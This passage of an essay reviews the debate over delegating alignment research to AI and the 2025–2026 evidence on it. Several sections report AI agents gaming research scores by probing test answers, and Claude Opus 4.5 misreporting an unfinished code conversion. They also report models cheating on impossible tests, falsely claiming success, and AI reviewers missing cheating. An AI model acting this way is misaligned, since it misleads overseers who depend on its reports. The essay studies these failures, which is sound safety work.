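Xu accused Wentworth of sliding from a modest claim, that some properties are hard to check, to a much stronger one, that most or all important properties are. Wentworth replied that he does not need the stronger claim. If an AI must have a certain property for people to survive, and they cannot check whether it does, that one property is enough to block outsourcing. He suggested three candidates:

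- whether the AI is strategically deceiving people;
- whether it builds another AI of its own;
- whether it applies concepts such as "human" or "dead" to new situations as people would.

Xu answered that strategic deception covers many kinds of behaviour, some of which people can detect. They could use these cases to learn how often their training methods produce deceptive AIs, and then change the methods or stop. Another commenter guessed that Xu would give this approach more than a 30% chance of working and Wentworth less than 5%. The commenter also doubted that companies would stop even if they caught an AI deceiving them.

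Wentworth's reply is the strongest part of his case, but it does not show that outsourcing must fail. An AI may have the necessary property even if nobody can confirm it, and people may be able to rule out enough dangerous cases to make the risk acceptable. Wentworth puts the chance that Christiano is basically right about verification at approximately zero, but he still gives a "significantly-nonzero probability" to AI successfully doing most alignment work. He does not expect that to be the usual result.

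### Would the argument rule out human research too?

The later reviewer of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, apparently the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, thought Wentworth had not engaged with the main hope of people who favour delegation. Their hope depends on ideas being easier to understand than to invent. If that were mostly false, she argued, open debate would not work at all, and someone who had solved alignment would be no more persuasive than someone with a wrong solution. Leike had similarly argued in 2022 that if people cannot judge alignment proposals even with AI help, they will also struggle to adopt good proposals from humans.

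Another participant in the 2022 debate worried instead that people would accept proposals too readily. In philosophy and cryptography, experts have often believed informal arguments with hidden flaws. Christiano replied that recognising a good attack on a code is still easier than devising one. Both can be true, because people may accept a flawed system for years and then see the flaw as soon as someone points it out. That delay would be dangerous if they had already used the system to build a superintelligence.

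Defenders of Wentworth's argument had replied that human expertise can grow. One commenter used this point to argue for delegation, reasoning that if today's researchers could solve alignment given much more time, they could probably also solve it with the help of many AIs of roughly human ability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes much the same argument in his *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, treating AIs that match top human experts as equivalent to more human labour. But if the AIs are weaker at exactly the work that people cannot check, the extra labour will not make up for the missing time. The commenter also acknowledged that some work is hard to divide among many researchers.

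### Starting with the research that people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the parts of alignment research that people can check through experiments, formal methods such as mathematical proof, or both. Developers would automate those parts first, do a huge amount of that research, and use the results to help automate conceptual research safely. For example, experiments might show how an AI's training affects its answers to questions that nobody can grade.

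Critics questioned how much of alignment fits the first category. They argued that research that makes AI more capable has objective measures of success, while alignment depends more on fallible human judgement. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith replied that much alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science, where people have judged results fairly well, or at least better than in philosophy or futurism. He agreed that researchers still need to understand what they are trying to measure well enough to notice when one test captures it better than another. Wentworth made this kind of mistake with the air conditioner.

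Another reader worried that the plan was unclear about how much work people would still have to do. Carlsmith wants AIs that match top experts at every task in alignment research, which would include judging whether individual results add up to a workable plan. People may slow everything down if they have to make that judgement themselves, but leaving it to the AIs means delegating the part that is hardest to check.

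Josh Clymer, another AI safety researcher, proposed a more direct way to address such questions in 2025. Developers would reward an AI for good habits of inquiry on questions whose answers they can grade, and rely on it to keep those habits on questions they cannot grade. This assumes the habits carry over, but an AI that had learned to be careful only where a grader would catch its mistakes could earn the same marks. One reply was that Clymer misreads what Wentworth means by "slop". Errors in slop are hard to detect, so good results on questions people can grade are only indirect evidence that an AI will avoid it.

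Leike has become more hopeful since his original proposal, writing in 2026 that alignment increasingly looks solvable. His judgement deserves some weight, because few people have worked on the problem for as long. But by Wentworth's argument, capable researchers could come to feel this way even if they were wrong, so confidence alone cannot settle the dispute. Experiments can at least test how well AIs do on research that people can grade, and whether what the AIs learn there carries over to other work.

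## What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 shows

### Does skill on checkable problems carry over?

In the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, a reader asked whether people would also test their AIs on problems that are easy to verify, such as old puzzles in physics or biology. Wentworth predicted that the same AIs would make verifiable breakthroughs in other fields and produce slop on alignment. He thought this likely even before looking at evidence, because hard-to-check problems differ systematically from easy-to-check ones. He also thought it was already happening in early 2025. AI was then doing its most impressive work in mathematics and programming competitions, and he saw more slop the harder the work was to check.

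However, his median guess was that strong AI still required about one more invention on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If strong AI works differently from those models, today's trend is much weaker evidence about it.

The first half of the prediction has come true. In 2026, AI systems settled mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and mathematicians or proof-checking software confirmed the results. But proofs are about the easiest research results to check, so these successes don't test the second half.

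A study by a team that included Anthropic researchers comes closer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, wanted to get true answers out of a language model when people cannot supply the right answers to train it on. One approach is to train on easy questions with known answers and hope that the result works on hard ones. Another uses no answers at all. It looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that behaves as truth should, for example by giving opposite verdicts on "yes" and "no" to the same question. Both approaches had done well on standard tests, but the researchers suspected that those tests were too kind. They built datasets with three difficulties that real problems often have:

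- **Something is more conspicuous than the truth.** The model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. When the prompt mentioned that some character agreed with one of them, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. On statements from a political fact-checking site, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning, even though the prompt asked which were factually correct.
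- **Nearly all the training examples are of one kind.** The task was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, after training on examples that were at least 99% safe. Given one sequence of each kind, almost every method ranked them correctly at most 75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.
- **Some questions have no definite answer.** The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, hoping for high confidence on the maths and low confidence on the opinions. The methods were about equally confident on both. As Canavan and colleagues noted, one of them ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

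Combining the two approaches or pooling many detectors sometimes helped, but never reliably. The best result on malicious commands came from a detector trained only on an unrelated set of easy statements. It ranked 87% of pairs correctly with the larger of two models and 67% with the smaller. So some skill carried over, more of it in the larger model, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

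The researchers tested Llama models from 2024, which had to answer without reasoning first, and left out methods that retrain the whole model. Their results are therefore weak evidence on whether a current AI would bring good research habits from physics to alignment, as Josh Clymer's proposal requires. They do show that a method can pass the usual tests and then track the wrong thing. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed, since people would use these methods where nobody knows the answers.

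Optimists can cite AI's existing success at some tasks without clear standards, such as writing, as evidence that skills carry over from checkable work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, even if they can't say exactly what makes it good. Training on those judgements can explain the skill without any carryover from checkable work.

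The evidence closest to Wentworth's prediction is one researcher's impression from using AIs, not an experimental result. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported that AIs seemed to "barely try at all" on very hard-to-check tasks, especially conceptual ones. He was mostly describing two models that Anthropic has since replaced, but he was using them for the kind of work AIs would have to do if alignment research were delegated to them.

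### Can AI already do alignment research?

AI can already do some alignment research when there is a score to improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A small language model labels training examples for a larger one and makes many mistakes. The task is to train the larger model on those labels so that it performs as well as it would have with correct labels.

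The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(larger model's accuracy with the method − small model's accuracy) / (larger model's accuracy with correct labels − small model's accuracy)

For example, if the small model were right 60% of the time and the larger one could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that brought the larger model to 70% would score 0.5.

Two of the human authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers for predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. This comparison favours the agents, which worked 800 hours in total, far more than two people can in a week. They also invented new methods and could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. But an hour of an agent's work cost only about $22, so developers can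 afford to give AI that advantage.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. On coding questions, they ran the programs to see which worked. They learned the answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found others.

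Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on fresh kinds of data. The best one worked on both maths and coding, and the other only on maths. They also tried a leading idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they applied the idea badly, but the failure shows that a score of 0.97 on small models is still far from a method that developers can use.

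The study supports Wentworth's critics in the dispute over checking. Jan Leike and his co-authors spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect this to change if developers reward only the final score, because agents may then find methods that work but that nobody understands.

In a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tackle ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. For each kind, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. A method's score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed, averaged over three to five public tests. The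 average was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve the result on even one test.

In all ten cases the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the problems. These ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

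The best methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions. The models' scores for this fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the study's check for lost ability because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

One experiment in the study resembles the plan to have each AI align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the agent again had a score to improve, and the score covered only known problems.

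In both studies people had to choose the measure, and Wen and colleagues expect this choice to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. Chen and colleagues found that when agents had only one test to improve on, their methods did not carry over to other tests. Somebody therefore has to understand a problem well enough to choose several good tests, which fits Wentworth's view that the client's knowledge limits the result. His critics can reply that choosing tests takes much less work than doing all the research.

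Neither study tested the agents on conceptual research, and Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to test AI on such work. Researchers could use problems that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, and see how well non-experts do with an AI's help. The non-experts would be in the position of Wentworth's client, and researchers could check their answers against the experts' judgments. Alternatively, they could give an AI research problems that people solved only after its training cutoff.

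### Do people catch the errors?

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research is mainly about AI that makes its work look better than it is. He once asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several tasks at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones, so the existing tests passed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. He had to ask directly whether it had done the conversion before it admitted that it hadn't.

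He often had a second AI review the work, much as Leike suggests. This helped, but the reviewers tended to believe the first AI's account of its work. Occasionally they missed cheating even when he had told them to look for that exact kind. Runs that cheated could also look better to a reviewer than honest runs that had achieved more. He fixed about 80% of one problem and 50% of another with prompts and reviews designed for those problems, but he needed his own judgement to design them. Leike may be right that people can judge a criticism once an AI has made it, but that doesn't help when the AI reviewer misses the problem.

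Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded work that looked successful to whoever graded it, and he doesn't think these models were scheming. Wentworth expects slop to arise in the same way. Greenblatt considers his worry close to Wentworth's, but he is more optimistic that some company employees will notice the problem and that people can reduce it. For tasks like his own, he gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work.

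Companies have a reason to fix this, since sloppy AI is bad for business. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith takes some comfort from that, but notes that the fix could come too late and that alignment may be harder to evaluate than other fields. Greenblatt adds that the benefit to alignment research depends heavily on how companies fix it. Better training data for commercial tasks may help little. A method that makes AI careful on every kind of task would help much more, at least if the AI isn't scheming.

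Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in April 2026 about coding tasks chosen to be impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. These figures show that the models will mislead people under pressure. But the testers knew in advance that any report of success was false, so the figures don't measure how often people are fooled when they don't already know the answer.

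### How safety research could mislead without any scheming

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people estimate how likely the next one is to be scheming. They argue that the estimate could be disastrously wrong even if the AI doing the research is not scheming. Their argument is close to Wentworth's slop argument, though they don't cite him.

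The argument begins with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Nobody can safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the powerful AI. Experts can get such judgements wrong for a long time. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to give up the idea. Physicists had time to correct their mistake, but developers who wrongly trust a powerful AI may not.

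Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some mistakes will also be unlike any a person would make. For example, an AI might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Reviewers will have more work to check, and some of it may eventually rest on arguments no person can follow.

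People can draw the wrong conclusion from several studies even if each one is sound. Suppose ten studies all suggest that an AI is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰). But if all ten also rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they all mislead if it is, the risk is at least 5%. More studies that rely on the same assumption will not reduce the risk below 5%. The same problem arose in the debate over *Godzilla Strategies*, where a second AI added little safety if it failed in the same circumstances as the first.

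Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume a particular theory of why chatbots behave as they do. People share assumptions as well, but copies of one AI also share training and internal parameters. In the August study, Claude models did the research, checked the code for cheating, and ran and graded the main behavioural audits, so a blind spot common to Claude models could have affected every stage. One reader of the Institute's paper compared the problem to mortgage investments before 2008. Analysts had used data from years when house prices only rose to estimate how likely loans were to fail together, so their models were badly wrong when prices fell.

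The paper considers two main remedies. Developers could train AI on easier tasks that resemble the hard ones, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it learns to design good tests of its own. To know whether it had, they would need either a reliable theory of how skills carry over or a way to judge the hard task, which they lacked to begin with. Developers could also break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make more reliably, for example by having two AIs debate it. Some of the smaller judgements may still be hard, and existing methods do not cover how to combine them when their errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can examine closely, and having one team hide errors in a set of papers to see whether another team can find them with AI help.

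Another reader thought the paper exaggerated the danger of false confidence. The reader argued that people will know AI research contains slop, even if they can't tell where, and will trust it less. Millions of AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones. On this view, the main problem is that AI helps much less than the number of papers suggests. That would be a safer failure than the one Wentworth describes, because people would know they had not solved alignment. But knowing this would protect them only if they distrusted the research enough and companies were willing to wait for something better.

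A third reader objected that the paper treats alignment research as a safety test for the next AI, whereas many people hope AI will build a whole new theory of alignment, doing centuries of human work in years. Wentworth also wants a theory, and some of it might consist of proofs that a computer could check. But people would still have to decide whether the theory's definitions capture what they care about.

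Better tools might make that kind of judgement easier. One commenter had been building an interface that shows which assumptions and datasets an AI's studies share, and lets a reader rerun each study with one click, but had not yet found a version useful enough to replace the usual way of working with AI agents.
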